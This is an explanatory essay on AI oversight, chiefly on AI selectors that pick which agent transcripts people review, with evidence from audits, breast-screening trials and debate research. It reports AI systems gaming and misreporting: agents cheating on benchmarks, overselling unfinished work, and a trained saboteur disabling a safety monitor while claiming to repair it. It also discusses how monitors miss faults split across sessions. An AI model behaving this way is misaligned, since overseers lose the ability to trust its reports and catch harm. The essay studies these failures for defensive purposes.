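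Lim and Neo had a person check 30 of their 1,200 audits, including the ones with the added rule. The person read the records on Docent, a tool for reviewing agents' work, without seeing the judge's verdicts. The person reached a decision on 28 and agreed with the judge on 25 of those. All three disagreements concerned agents that edited files when the user had only asked a question. The person didn't count changes to comments and documentation, but under the written standard any edit counted. By the person's standard, only about 55% of the cases that the judge flagged in this category were real. Lim and Neo kept the written standard, but another overseer might reasonably have preferred the person's.

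A person had a much larger part in a January 2026 test. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless ones. An auditing agent held about 2,100 conversations and wrote a report on each model. The reports and average scores exposed only one saboteur. Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to read transcripts and identified all five models correctly.

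The agent had almost always flagged sabotage correctly in individual conversations, but the evidence disappeared when it summarised thousands of them, because even the harmless models misbehaved in minor ways. Bowman found the evidence by reading the conversations with the highest scores. In this case, the agent was good at choosing what a person should read but poor at explaining what the conversations showed overall. That is encouraging for selectors, although the test didn't compare the agent's choices with randomly chosen conversations, and an expert auditor may get more from a selection than most overseers would.

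The saboteurs also made little effort to hide. One disabled a safety monitor while claiming to repair it, and another wrote in its reasoning that it had a hidden goal of sabotage. Even so, Bowman missed some of the plainest evidence. When one saboteur had to continue a sentence about the next time it was deployed, it wrote that it planned to insert backdoors into Anthropic's systems.

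## Selectors in working use

AI companies, research groups and government institutes already use AI systems to choose which records people read. Most of these selectors search transcripts of AI agents. Evidence from working use is less precise than evidence from experiments, because usually nobody knows how many faults a collection of records contains. Medicine has a longer record, as radiologists have used software to direct their attention within mammograms since the late 1990s.

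### From a vague worry to a search

Docent is a tool for searching large collections of agent transcripts. *Introducing Docent* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a way to find broken tasks, unexpected behaviour and an agent's weaknesses within minutes.

A person often starts with a worry such as "the agent cheats". This is too vague for a model to apply consistently to thousands of transcripts. Transluce's *Rubric Refinement* describes how Docent turns the worry into a rubric, a written procedure for deciding whether a transcript shows the behaviour:

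1. The user describes the behaviour in ordinary words.
2. A model reads a sample of the transcripts and drafts a rubric.
3. The model asks about unclear cases, for instance whether changing an outdated test counts as cheating.
4. The user answers, and the model revises the rubric until it matches what the user meant.
5. Another model applies the rubric to the whole collection, and the user can filter for the matches.

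This is a practical answer to criteria drift, since users settle their standards while looking at real examples. But Docent picks the examples, so it influences the standards. *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* (Schwettmann, 2025) suggests showing rubrics to human experts in sensitive areas, because even people disagree about what counts as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

Transluce now recommends a different workflow, the analysis plan, in which the user's coding agent writes a short program. Query steps select transcripts by recorded facts, such as the model or the score, and reading steps have a language model answer a question about each one. The user can inspect every step. Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) explains that coding agents may cherry-pick examples and present a misleading story, and that such mistakes aren't apparent in the final output.

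In Transluce's demonstration, the plan took 200 successful attempts at SWE-rebench, a software engineering test, and had a model score each for cheating. Transluce found cases of cheating in about 15 minutes. Anyone who reads the plan can see that it left out failed attempts, so it could not reveal cheating that didn't work. Being able to see this is an advantage, because a selector's choice of cases is normally the hardest part of its work to check. However, users can set Docent to approve the reading steps automatically, and then perhaps nobody reads the plan.

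Transluce's *Analysis Plans* also advises users not to ask a model to confirm a hypothesis. A model asked to compare two transcripts is likely to report a difference even when no valid one exists. It is safer to have the model measure each transcript separately and let a person compare the results.

### Faults found in benchmarks

Many of Docent's published findings are faults in benchmarks, the standard tests of what models can do. On InterCode, a benchmark of hacking ability, Docent revealed that the test environment lacked software packages the agent tried to use. When Transluce added them, the success rate of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rose from 68.6% to 78%, so the original score had understated the model's ability.

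Docent also helped explain why GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 percentage points below the older GPT-5 Codex on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. According to 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, which describes some of Transluce's research, the newer model ran out of time in 49% of attempts and the older one in 29%. The lower score therefore reflected time-outs more than weaker ability.

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran nine models on nine benchmarks, with 21,730 attempts in all. They applied Docent rubrics to 1,634 transcripts from three of the benchmarks and used Docent on a fourth, TAU-bench. They found several kinds of fault:

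- An agent supplied with TAU-bench, a customer-service test, had real test questions among its worked examples. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this only after paying for the runs, and discarded the results.
- AssistantBench, a web research test, told agents to leave the answer blank if they couldn't find it, but the software running the agents gave conflicting instructions. Some models explained why they were abstaining, and the benchmark treated the explanation as an answer.
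- In eight cases, agents found the benchmark's answers online.
- In roughly 40% of failed tasks on the three benchmarks, the agent met at least one obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file, though the obstacle may not have caused the failure.

Agents also booked flights with the wrong credit card. The benchmark scores both that mistake and declining to answer as zero, so an overseer would have to read the transcript to learn how serious the failure was.

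Government evaluators work similarly. CAISI, a US government centre, describes in *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* how it uses AI to find cheating in its own tests. The UK AI Security Institute's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* explains how to use the institute's open-source alternative to Docent.

### How sessions reach staff

Companies also use these tools on their own systems. Transluce reports that more than 25 organisations have used Docent, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and that it was part of the safety analysis before Anthropic released Claude 4.

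Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* suggests how much reading automated review can save. AI judges searched real coding sessions for overselling, such as declaring unfinished work done. They reported severe cases in 1.8% of 4,788 sessions from a public collection and 0.1% of 3,627 sessions from Transluce's own work. Together, that is about 90 of 8,415 sessions. At seven minutes per session, a person could read those 90 in under 11 hours but would need about 980 hours to read the full set. Anyone who read only the 90 would be relying on the judges having correctly cleared the other 99%.

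Investigators may have to rely on such tools. When METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated an attack involving AI agents, it had more than a thousand extremely long transcripts. It delegated much of the analysis to what it called "often-unreliable AI agents". OpenAI redacted some of the exact quantities from the report, which makes it harder for outsiders to estimate what share of the record people could have read.

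### What developers check for themselves

Most people who oversee coding agents decide for themselves what to read, without a separate selector. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. All used agents at least weekly, and 13 had seven or more years of programming experience. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did.

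The developers set limits before an agent started and planned the task with it, but rarely watched it work. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest this was because they gave agents small tasks that finished quickly. The developers talked most about reviewing the finished work, and had four shortcuts for doing so:

- They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
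- They skimmed the code and the agent's explanations for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. One developer shipped a feature in a programming language that they hadn't known a month earlier.

The agent writes the explanations, helps write the plan and often writes the tests, so it largely determines what its overseer sees. An agent that rewrote a failing test could easily pass this kind of review. One developer gave two agents the same prompt and felt more confident when they agreed, but agents with similar training may make the same mistake.

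The shortcuts are understandable, because developers found an agent's code slower to read than their own and had to review it again after every requested fix in case the agent had changed something else. One participant did read and approve every line, because colleagues relied on that person's exact knowledge of the code when making decisions.

Interviews can't show how many faults these habits miss. The participants were also heavy users at well-resourced companies, so people with less experience or larger tasks may oversee agents differently.

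### Automation bias, anchoring and complacency

Mitchell and colleagues argue that doing oversight gradually makes people worse at it. They draw on research into three tendencies. Automation bias is accepting a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Anchoring makes people more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. Complacency leads operators to stop watching a system closely when it seldom needs intervention. They also cite Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation", which is that the more a machine can do, the less practice its operator gets and the less prepared the operator is for the rare case that needs a person.

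A selector could trigger all three. An engineer who receives a session labelled "probably harmless" may anchor on the label. After 100 nights without a serious fault, the same engineer may skim all 17 records.

Much of this evidence comes from older kinds of automation, and some of the evidence on AI agents comes from users' own reports. Mitchell and colleagues also cite signs of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but writing an essay is very different from reviewing an agent's work. They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that users evaluate a search engine's results but authorise an agent's actions, and that agents are changing too fast for people to keep up. Settling whether people will adapt would take studies that follow overseers for months.

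Some of their remedies would suit a selector well. The engineer could record a verdict on each session before seeing the selector's. The company could also plant known faults in an agent's work and give the engineer a break or more training after a miss. Planted faults can test both the selector and the engineer, which matters because a fault can affect the decision only if the selector chooses the session containing it and the engineer notices it.

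### Sending people the cases where they help

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested a selector that sends people only the cases on which an AI rater has low confidence. The task was to judge whether 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, Google's language model, were factually accurate. The AI rater searched the web and judged each sentence up to 50 times. Its confidence was the share of those judgements that agreed with the most common one.

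The AI rater was right on 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of several people. But on the 280 sentences where the AI rater's confidence was 62% or less, people were right on 71.3% and the AI rater on 60.5%. Using human votes for those 280 and AI verdicts for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The improvement came from choosing the right sentences to send to people, since sending 280 at random would probably have lowered accuracy from 87.7% to about 86.7%.

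The researchers then tested nine kinds of AI assistance on the uncertain cases. Raters who saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time when the AI was right, but did worse than unassisted raters when it was wrong. Showing only search results and quoted evidence raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI was right and did not lower it when the AI was wrong. Showing two opposing arguments, a simple form of debate, made no clear difference. A selector may therefore be safer if it shows evidence but withholds its verdict.

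With this kind of evidence, overall accuracy reached 91.3%, though some raters had gained practice by then. In a later round with practised raters, the same division of labour reached 90.3%, but evidence no longer gave a significant benefit, so practice may explain part of the earlier gain. Verdicts and confidence scores made raters less accurate in this round. Individual raters' unassisted accuracy had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, so repeated checking can improve people's judgement, at least over a short period and when they do the work themselves.

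The selector misses cases where the AI rater was confident but wrong. The published accuracies imply about 125 such errors among the 1,638 sentences that no person checked, so even perfect human ratings of the other 280 could have raised overall accuracy only to about 93.5%. The errors can be counted because Jain and colleagues had reliable answers for every sentence, which an overseer in daily work would not have.

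### Breast screening with marks and with risk scores

Breast screening resembles a search for rare faults. Radiologists find about five cancers per 1,000 women, a rate only slightly higher than the engineer's 30 bad sessions in 10,000. Screening also has a later check on what the radiologists missed, in the form of interval cancers, which are diagnosed when women develop symptoms after a clear result but before their next appointment.

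The older approach, computer-aided detection, marks suspicious areas of the mammogram. A radiologist reads the image, looks at the marks and decides whether to call the woman back for more tests. *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton et al., 2007) covers 43 US clinics, seven of which adopted the software. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman et al., 2015) compares about 496,000 readings made with the software and 130,000 made without it.

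A newer approach uses AI to decide how many radiologists read each woman's images. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to AI-supported screening or to standard screening with two radiologists. In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, and one read the rest. The latest results appeared in *The Lancet* in January 2026, and Ya Libnan's *AI helped doctors find 29% more breast cancers* (2026) describes the trial for general readers.

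| | Marks (Fenton) | Marks (Lehman) | Risk scores (MASAI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000, without and with software | 4.15 and 4.20 | 4.1 and 4.1 | 5.0 and 6.4 |
| Share of known cancers caught | 80.4% and 84.0% | 87.3% and 85.3% | 73.8% and 80.5% |
| Healthy women called back | 9.8% and 12.8% | 8.6% and 8.4% | about 1.5% in both groups |
| Human work | all images read, plus the marks; biopsies up about 20% | all images read, plus the marks | readings down 44% |

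The marks brought little benefit. In the clinics that Fenton and colleagues studied, false alarms clearly rose. The share of cancers caught also rose, but that could be due to chance. Lehman and colleagues found no improvement on any of these measures. Among radiologists who worked both with and without marks, the odds of catching a cancer were about half as high with the marks. One possible reason is that radiologists looked less carefully at unmarked areas.

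MASAI's results are much better. Some cancers grow too slowly to cause harm, so finding more isn't necessarily a benefit, and the interval cancers are an important check. Their rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group. The difference could be due to chance, but these rates are good evidence that the large reduction in reading didn't lead radiologists to miss many more cancers.

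The comparison doesn't prove that sorting is better than marking. MASAI used much newer software, and its radiologists also saw marks on the riskier images. The older studies were not randomised and took place in the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram.

Researchers are now testing selection on a larger scale in England's EDITH trial, which will invite nearly 700,000 women. The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world's largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that recruitment has begun. Hall's *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (2026) describes a test at a later stage of screening, the ScreenTrustMRI trial, in which AI picked out high-risk women whose mammograms had looked clear. Among those who then had an MRI scan, the rate of "early detection failure" was less than a fifth of the rate among those who didn't.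 The equivalent for an AI overseer would be to use a different method to examine sessions that the first review had cleared.

### What carries over to AI oversight

The most useful lesson from screening is to test the person and the selector together. Software that detects cancers well by itself may not help radiologists find them, and only comparing radiologists' decisions with and without the software will show whether it does. MASAI also suggests that a selector can help more by shifting human effort to risky cases than by marking everything a person already reads.

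However, at least one radiologist still read each woman's images in MASAI, and the AI saved work by removing second readings. The trial didn't test letting an AI clear cases that nobody reads, as the engineer's selector does with 9,983 sessions.

Tumours also don't start to look more harmless when a hospital adopts new software. But an AI agent could become harder to catch if developers train it on verdicts that depend on the selector, because that training would reward misconduct the selector overlooks.

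Doctors also agree in advance on what they are looking for, and a biopsy can usually confirm whether they have found it. Overseers of AI often lack such a standard, as in the disagreement over edited comments in Lim and Neo's audits. A selector's detection rate isn't meaningful until people agree on what counts as a fault.

Missed cancers often show up within a few years because they grow. A leaked customer record may never be discovered, or may never be traced to the session that caused it. By the time a fault appears, the company may have replaced both the agent and the selector.

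### The faults nobody was shown

Field reports on AI selectors rarely estimate how many faults the selectors missed. Kapoor and colleagues checked a sample of the transcripts that Docent had flagged, which measures false alarms but not misses. AuditBench measures misses, but only of planted faults.

Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, made one of the few estimates outside planted tests. They used two models to scan transcripts for four kinds of benchmark flaw, and had people grade both flagged and unflagged transcripts. They gave each graded transcript a weight to represent the ones nobody graded. If people graded 25 of 500 unflagged transcripts and found one flaw, for instance, it would count as 20. The table gives the estimated share of flawed transcripts that each scanner flagged:

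| Flaw | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Either scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent can get at the answer | 70% | 42% | 75% |
| Unclear answer format | 25% | 45% | 61% |
| Answer is easy to guess | 93% | 44% | 93% |
| Broken tools | 74% | 17% | 78% |

Used together, the two scanners still missed 7% to 39% of the flawed transcripts and wrongly flagged 13% to 20% of the sound ones. But they were useful in CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce published research. There they found tasks where an agent could read the answer in the plotting code without running the analysis.

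These estimates are rough because the graders found few real flaws. The 17% figure, for example, could plausibly be anywhere from 0% to 46%. The graders could also see the scanners' output, so anchoring may have made them less likely to notice flaws the scanners missed. In that case, the true miss rates would be higher.

A company could make the same kind of estimate by also checking cleared sessions at random and publishing the results. Mohl and colleagues calculate that if human graders recognise 80% of flaws, finding none in about 75 transcripts is enough to rule out a flaw rate of 5% or more. This would still cover only faults that leave a trace in the record. In METR's investigation, a small fraction of the agents' activity was missing from the data, so no selector could have picked it for review.

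## Whether the approach keeps working as AI systems grow

Selectors already save people a lot of reading, and people can still follow most of what today's agents do. As AI systems grow, the approach will probably keep working only if selectors improve about as fast as the targets they examine.

### Why selectors might keep up

The main reason for optimism is that faults often take a lot of work to find but little to check. Finding a prompt that makes a coding assistant insert malware into a user's program could take thousands of attempts. Once a selector has found one, anyone can rerun the prompt and inspect the code. The same is true of explanations, because a few reruns with an edited prompt can confirm what caused an error, as in the tests by Karvonen and colleagues.

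Checks that take little effort also let developers train selectors on a large scale. They can automatically reward a selector for each finding that passes the check, much as they train models on mathematics problems with known answers. Training material is plentiful because every target produces transcripts and internal activity. Transluce has trained models this way to search for prompts that cause unwanted behaviour, with another language model judging the results. The searches covered more than 40 million tokens and found hallucinations, anger at users and replies that reinforced a user's delusions.

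With enough of this training, a selector could become far better than people at finding faults without being exceptional at anything else. Its improvement would then depend less on general progress in AI, which matters because a general-purpose assistant may become good enough at oversight only when the systems it has to examine are already dangerous. The small model that beat GPT-4o-mini at describing neurons is an early sign that specialisation works, though descriptions of neurons are much easier to score than claims of deception.

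The argument is weaker for natural faults that the selector misses, because no easy check reveals them and practice on planted faults may not help in finding them. Some faults, such as a shortcut that fools expert programmers, are also hard to confirm even after a selector points them out. Optimists reply that complicated faults should break down into simple parts that people can check one at a time.

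Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, offers a different reason for hope in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* (2024). In the cases Shlegeris considers most important, people could judge any one action if they spent long enough on it, but they don't have time to do so for every action. Oversight then depends on how much human effort is available per action. A company with 1,000 hours of review time for a million actions has 3.6 seconds for each. If a selector can safely rule out all but 1,000 of them, the company has an hour for each one that remains.

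Shlegeris thinks this will describe the first dangerous systems well, because they may not be much smarter than people. A project that spent its whole budget on one of their actions could probably work out whether that action was harmful. Larger models may also learn more from each training example, so developers could collect fewer human judgements and spend more on each. On this view, most of the limits below are costs that a selector can reduce, though costs can still rise faster than budgets.

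### Too many false alarms

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight a company's AI research needs and how much it achieves. Growth in AI output could widen this gap quickly. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) argues that the capacity to review AI output is unlikely to grow with its volume.

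Suppose a company's agents complete a million sessions, ten of which contain a serious fault. The selector flags 99% of the faulty sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones, so it flags about ten faulty sessions and 10,000 clean ones. A flagged session is about a hundred times as likely to be faulty as one picked at random from the full million, but an engineer who reads 100 randomly chosen flagged sessions still has only about a 10% chance of finding a faulty one. Reading every flagged session would take about 1,170 hours at seven minutes each.

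A 1% false-alarm rate may also be optimistic, since the two scanners that Mohl and colleagues tested together raised false alarms far more often.

The engineer needs a better top 100, and there are several ways to get one:

| How the company chooses the pool | Sessions in pool | Bad sessions in pool | Bad sessions found in 100 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selector | 1,000,000 | 10 | 0.001 |
| All flagged sessions | 10,010 | 9.9 | 0.1 |
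| Stricter cut-off: 60% of bad sessions and 0.01% of clean ones | 106 | 6 | 5.7 |
| Second check that keeps 90% of flagged bad sessions and 1% of false alarms | 109 | 8.9 | 8.2 |
| Second check that keeps 90% of flagged bad sessions and 50% of false alarms | 5,009 | 8.9 | 0.2 |

The stricter cut-off misses four of the ten bad sessions but finds 57 times as many as the loose one. A second check helps little if it repeats the first one's false alarms, as it probably will if both use similar models.

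Grouping similar flags would also help. If 9,000 of the false alarms come from one harmless habit, the engineer can read a few of them and dismiss the rest. The engineer will then find about one bad session by reviewing 100 of the remaining flags. But a bad session that resembles the harmless habit could be dismissed with the group.

Reducing false alarms usually means missing more faults, and an honest report of a monitor's results should allow for that. The UK AI Security Institute revised a cheating-detection monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and tested it on cases of cheating that people had identified. The institute then described the monitor's results as lower bounds on the number of attempts to cheat.

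If the company's output grows tenfold and the share of bad sessions stays the same, there will be 100 bad sessions instead of ten, but 100 reviews will find the same number of them as before. That may be enough if the bad sessions have a common cause, because finding one could lead to a repair that prevents them all, but it isn't enough if each has a different cause.

### Faults that no single session shows

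Even a perfect ranking of individual sessions can miss a fault that arises only from several sessions together. Suppose a coding agent makes three changes in separate sessions. In the first, it makes a program save each customer request to a log file, which helps with debugging. In the second, it adds the log folder to the nightly backup. In the third, it moves the backups to a cheaper outside server. An engineer might approve each change, but the three changes together send customer records to an outside company.

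A selector that scores sessions one at a time would rank all three sessions near the bottom. Scoring combinations instead is impractical without some way to narrow them down, because 10,000 sessions contain about 50 million pairs and 167 billion groups of three. A million sessions contain about a million times as many groups of three.

Inspecting a network's components one at a time has the same weakness. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) points out that a network of neurons can be deceptive even though no single neuron can, because deception depends on how the parts interact. Breaking a system into simple parts is therefore only enough if those parts cannot work together towards a bad outcome.

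A selector can check fewer combinations by comparing only sessions that have something in common, such as a file they both changed. Suppose each of the 10,000 sessions changes three files, and each file appears in 15 sessions. Then at most 210,000 pairs share a file. The selector could also start from a possible harm, such as customer records on an outside server, and trace back through the changes that made it possible. It should then show the engineer all three sessions together, which takes 21 minutes to review instead of seven.

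These methods work well when the selector has information about what links the sessions or what harm to look for, but badly when the link is unusual or the harm depends on a change the agent has not made yet.

### The right session and the wrong verdict

An overseer can also receive the right evidence and not understand it. Suppose an agent weakens a bank's encryption by changing how a program generates random numbers. An engineer who isn't an expert in cryptography could read the changed lines several times and still approve them.

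More time helps overseers understand many obscure faults, as Shlegeris expects. The selector can also demonstrate the harm a fault causes. For example, if it exploits a weakness in the encryption to read a test customer's records, an engineer can see the harm without following the mathematics.

An opponent's arguments may also help people who lack expertise. Carro and colleagues had people judge claims about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, and arranged for about half of them to start with a false belief. Reading a debate between two AI systems raised the share of correct judgements from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single AI adviser made no significant difference (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Combining several people's judgements by weighted voting raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Guessing would be right half the time, and even the best of these methods got about a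 third of judgements wrong.

People often judge an answer by its appearance when they can't judge its content. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people took fluent writing or citations as a sign of accuracy. They also cite evidence that people prefer and trust models that flatter them. A selector trained on users' ratings could exploit both tendencies.

Paul Christiano, who now heads the Alignment Research Center, describes a more serious version of this problem in *Returning to ARC* (2026). At some point, people may be unable to recognise malicious behaviour even when an AI system points it out, or to tell whether an assistant has found a real threat or raised a false alarm. Christiano says that nobody knows when this will happen, and that many safety methods could fail at about the same time because they all depend on people recognising the behaviour.

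In the example with 109 sessions, nine of them bad, an engineer who can't tell real warnings from false ones could act on every warning and block 100 harmless pieces of work, or ignore them and let all nine faults through. The engineer could keep a record of which past warnings proved right, but it would be of little help against a new kind of threat, or against a selector that is honest only when someone can check its warnings.

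### Errors that nobody can locate

Breaking a complicated claim into simple parts helps only if someone can find the part that is wrong. Suppose two debaters argue about whether 8,051 is a prime number. A quick test shows that it isn't, without revealing its factors. The dishonest debater still claims that it is prime and splits the claim into two smaller ones, that no number from 2 to 50 divides it and that no number from 51 to 89 does. (If 8,051 isn't prime, it must have a prime factor no larger than 89.) The honest debater can try all the divisors and find that 83 × 97 = 8,051, so the second claim is false.

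Now suppose the number has 600 digits and is the product of two large primes. The quick test still works, but no known method can factor the number in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. Both debaters know that one of the two smaller claims is false, but neither can tell which, a difficulty known as the obfuscated arguments problem.

The honest debater can say that a long argument must contain an error somewhere, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a correct one. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong, a judge who checks 20 at random has a 2% chance of seeing the error. If the judge misses it, the argument looks like a correct one. The problem also arises outside mathematics. Barnes and Christiano reported it in 2020 after experiments in which people debated physics questions.

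Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose a form of debate in which the honest side doesn't have to locate the error. One debater, the prover, argues for a claim, and the other, the estimator, assigns probabilities:

1. The prover divides the claim into a few subclaims.
2. The estimator gives the probability that each subclaim is true.
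3. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low.
4. They repeat these steps for that subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge.

The prover's reward grows with the error in the estimator's probability, but only if the prover correctly says whether that probability is too high or too low. Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither debater knows which. The estimator can give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and still be certain that the whole argument fails. Whichever subclaim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimator's probability is only 10 percentage points too low. If the prover hides the error again at the next level, the estimator will be off by only about one point. The prover therefore gains almost nothing by hiding an error that it can't locate itself.

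This result depends on several assumptions. The most important is that a correct argument doesn't collapse if a few of its subclaims turn out to be doubtful. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this stability. If no subclaim has more than a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, a stable argument satisfies

$$P(\text{conclusion changes}) \le \rho\,\varepsilon$$

where $\rho$ measures how sensitive the conclusion is to errors. Suppose two thirds of studies find that a drug works. A quarter of those studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so $\rho$ is 4. If an argument needs all of 1,000 steps to be correct, $\rho$ is 1,000.

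The other assumptions are that the AI systems can answer every subclaim in the honest argument and that people judge the final subclaims correctly. Each claim must also divide into only a few subclaims at a time, because the estimator's computation grows with $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims. That factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so the general method would need a lot of computation even for the small example above.

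The honest prover's guaranteed reward can also be very small. For an argument with $d$ levels, it is $1/\rho^{d+1}$. With three levels, this is 1/256 if $\rho$ is 4 and 1/10,000 if $\rho$ is 10. Developers would have to detect these small differences in reward during training.

When the only available argument is unstable, the method rejects it even if it is correct. That is the safer mistake, but an AI system could be right about a piece of code and have no way to convince the judge. This may be common in software, where one wrong line can make a whole program insecure. The theorem's original proof was wrong because of how it defined stability, and three of its authors found and corrected the error.

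A working system would need more than this theorem. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, outlines an argument that an AI research agent will not sabotage its developer's work. The argument depends on four claims: the agent has become good at debate, being good at debate makes it mostly honest, it stays honest in use, and its users can tolerate some errors. Prover-estimator debate supports only the second claim.

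### Who oversees the selector

As targets become harder to understand, their selectors need more ability too, and an able selector is itself hard to oversee. Developers have roughly three options:

| Selector | Advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller and specialised | less able to pursue a hidden aim, and cheaper to test | it may not understand what the target did |
| As capable as the target | it can follow the target's work | it may share the target's faults or aims |
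| A chain, each link slightly stronger than the last | no link has to oversee a much stronger system | one failure can mislead every later link |

The smaller selector seems the best choice while it can still follow the target's work. Its developers can test it repeatedly on planted faults, and its narrow training gives it fewer abilities to misuse. If developers used it only for audits and never trained the target on its verdicts, the target would have fewer chances to learn the selector's weaknesses. But then they couldn't use the selector to correct the target during training.

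A selector as capable as the AI being inspected is probably more useful against honest mistakes than against deliberate deception. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case describe a circular dependence when AI systems help write the monitors, tests and logging software that will later oversee AI. A dishonest system could weaken these tools before anyone used them. A company could reduce this risk by having people, or a much simpler system, write and test the logging software.

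### What happens as the gap widens

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured how well weaker models oversee stronger ones in debate and three other games. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a secret enemy. In backdoor code, one model hides a flaw in a program and another looks for it. In a war game, one model simulates an escape from its developer and another tries to prevent it.

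They measured both general capability and skill at each game in Elo points, a rating system from chess. If the overseer's rating is $G$ and the opponent's is $H$, the overseer's chance of winning is

$$P=\frac{1}{1+10^{(H-G)/400}}$$

A player rated 400 points higher therefore wins about 91% of the time. General capability came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers. From these ratings, Engels and colleagues estimated how often oversight would succeed if the target were 400 points more capable in general:

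| Game | Successful oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | 10.0% |
| War game | 9.4% |

Debate looks best only because a judge who guesses is right half the time. Oversight generally succeeded even less often as the capability gap between the overseer and the system it oversees grew. In the backdoor code task, greater general capability also helped attackers more than overseers. Stronger attackers more often produced flawed code that worked, though they didn't hide the flaws better.

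The estimates already allow for a chain of overseers, in which each model, once overseen, oversees the next. Whether a chain helps depends on which side has the advantage when both are equally capable. Suppose skill at a game rises point for point with general capability, the overseer has a 400-point advantage over an equally capable target, and the actual target is 800 points more capable than the overseer. A single overseer is then 400 points behind at the game and succeeds 9% of the time. With four steps of 200 points, each overseer is 200 points ahead and succeeds 76% of the time, and all four succeed in 33% of cases.

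If the target has a 100-point advantage over an equally capable overseer, a chain lowers the success rate, from 0.6% with a single overseer to 0.3% with a chain of two. A chain of selectors is therefore worth building only for tasks in which finding faults is easier than hiding them. Engels and colleagues also treat the steps as independent, but a dishonest model in the middle of a real chain could help every model after it.

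The models in these games are now old, and they deceived because they were prompted to. More recent experiments show that results depend heavily on the method of oversight. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, debate improved judges' scores by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two pairings, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without checking them.

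A small selector must therefore still recognise faults better than its overseer does. One critique produced nearly all of the benefit, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference, which helps an overseer with little time.

The best format may also change as the gap in ability between the judge and the AI advisers grows. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two AI advisers work through their disagreement step by step instead of debating. Compared with debate, this improved the weakest judge's results by an average of 6.3% but worsened two stronger judges' results by 3.7% and 2.8%. A weak judge may find an agreed answer easier to check, but two advisers with the same fault could agree on a wrong answer.

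Another promising method is formal checking, which tests whether an agent's actions satisfy precisely stated rules. *FormalJudge* (2026) found that ordinary AI judges became less accurate at detecting deception as the deceiving agents grew larger. With formal checks, accuracy stayed above 90% for agents of every size, and a judge with 7 billion parameters did well against agents with 72 billion. This is strong evidence that a small overseer can sometimes oversee a much larger agent, at least for faults that break a rule someone has thought to write down.

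Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make deployed AI agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected.

### Estimating the risk without inspection

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is working on a method that wouldn't require people to recognise bad behaviour in individual cases. It aims to calculate how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe from the model's structure. Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues (2025), in *Competing with sampling*, write the quantity of interest as

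$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[C(M(x))\big]$$

where $M(x)$ is the model's output for input $x$, $D$ is a distribution of inputs, and $C$ is a detector that gives 1 for a catastrophic output and 0 for any other. The average is the probability of catastrophe, and developers would train the model to lower it.

Testing the model on random inputs is a poor way to estimate a very small probability. The chance that ten dice all land on six is about 1 in 60 million, so it would take about 180 million throws of all ten to be 95% sure of seeing it happen. Raising 1/6 to the tenth power gives the probability immediately. But this calculation is wrong if the dice are glued together, so a good method has to detect that kind of dependence.

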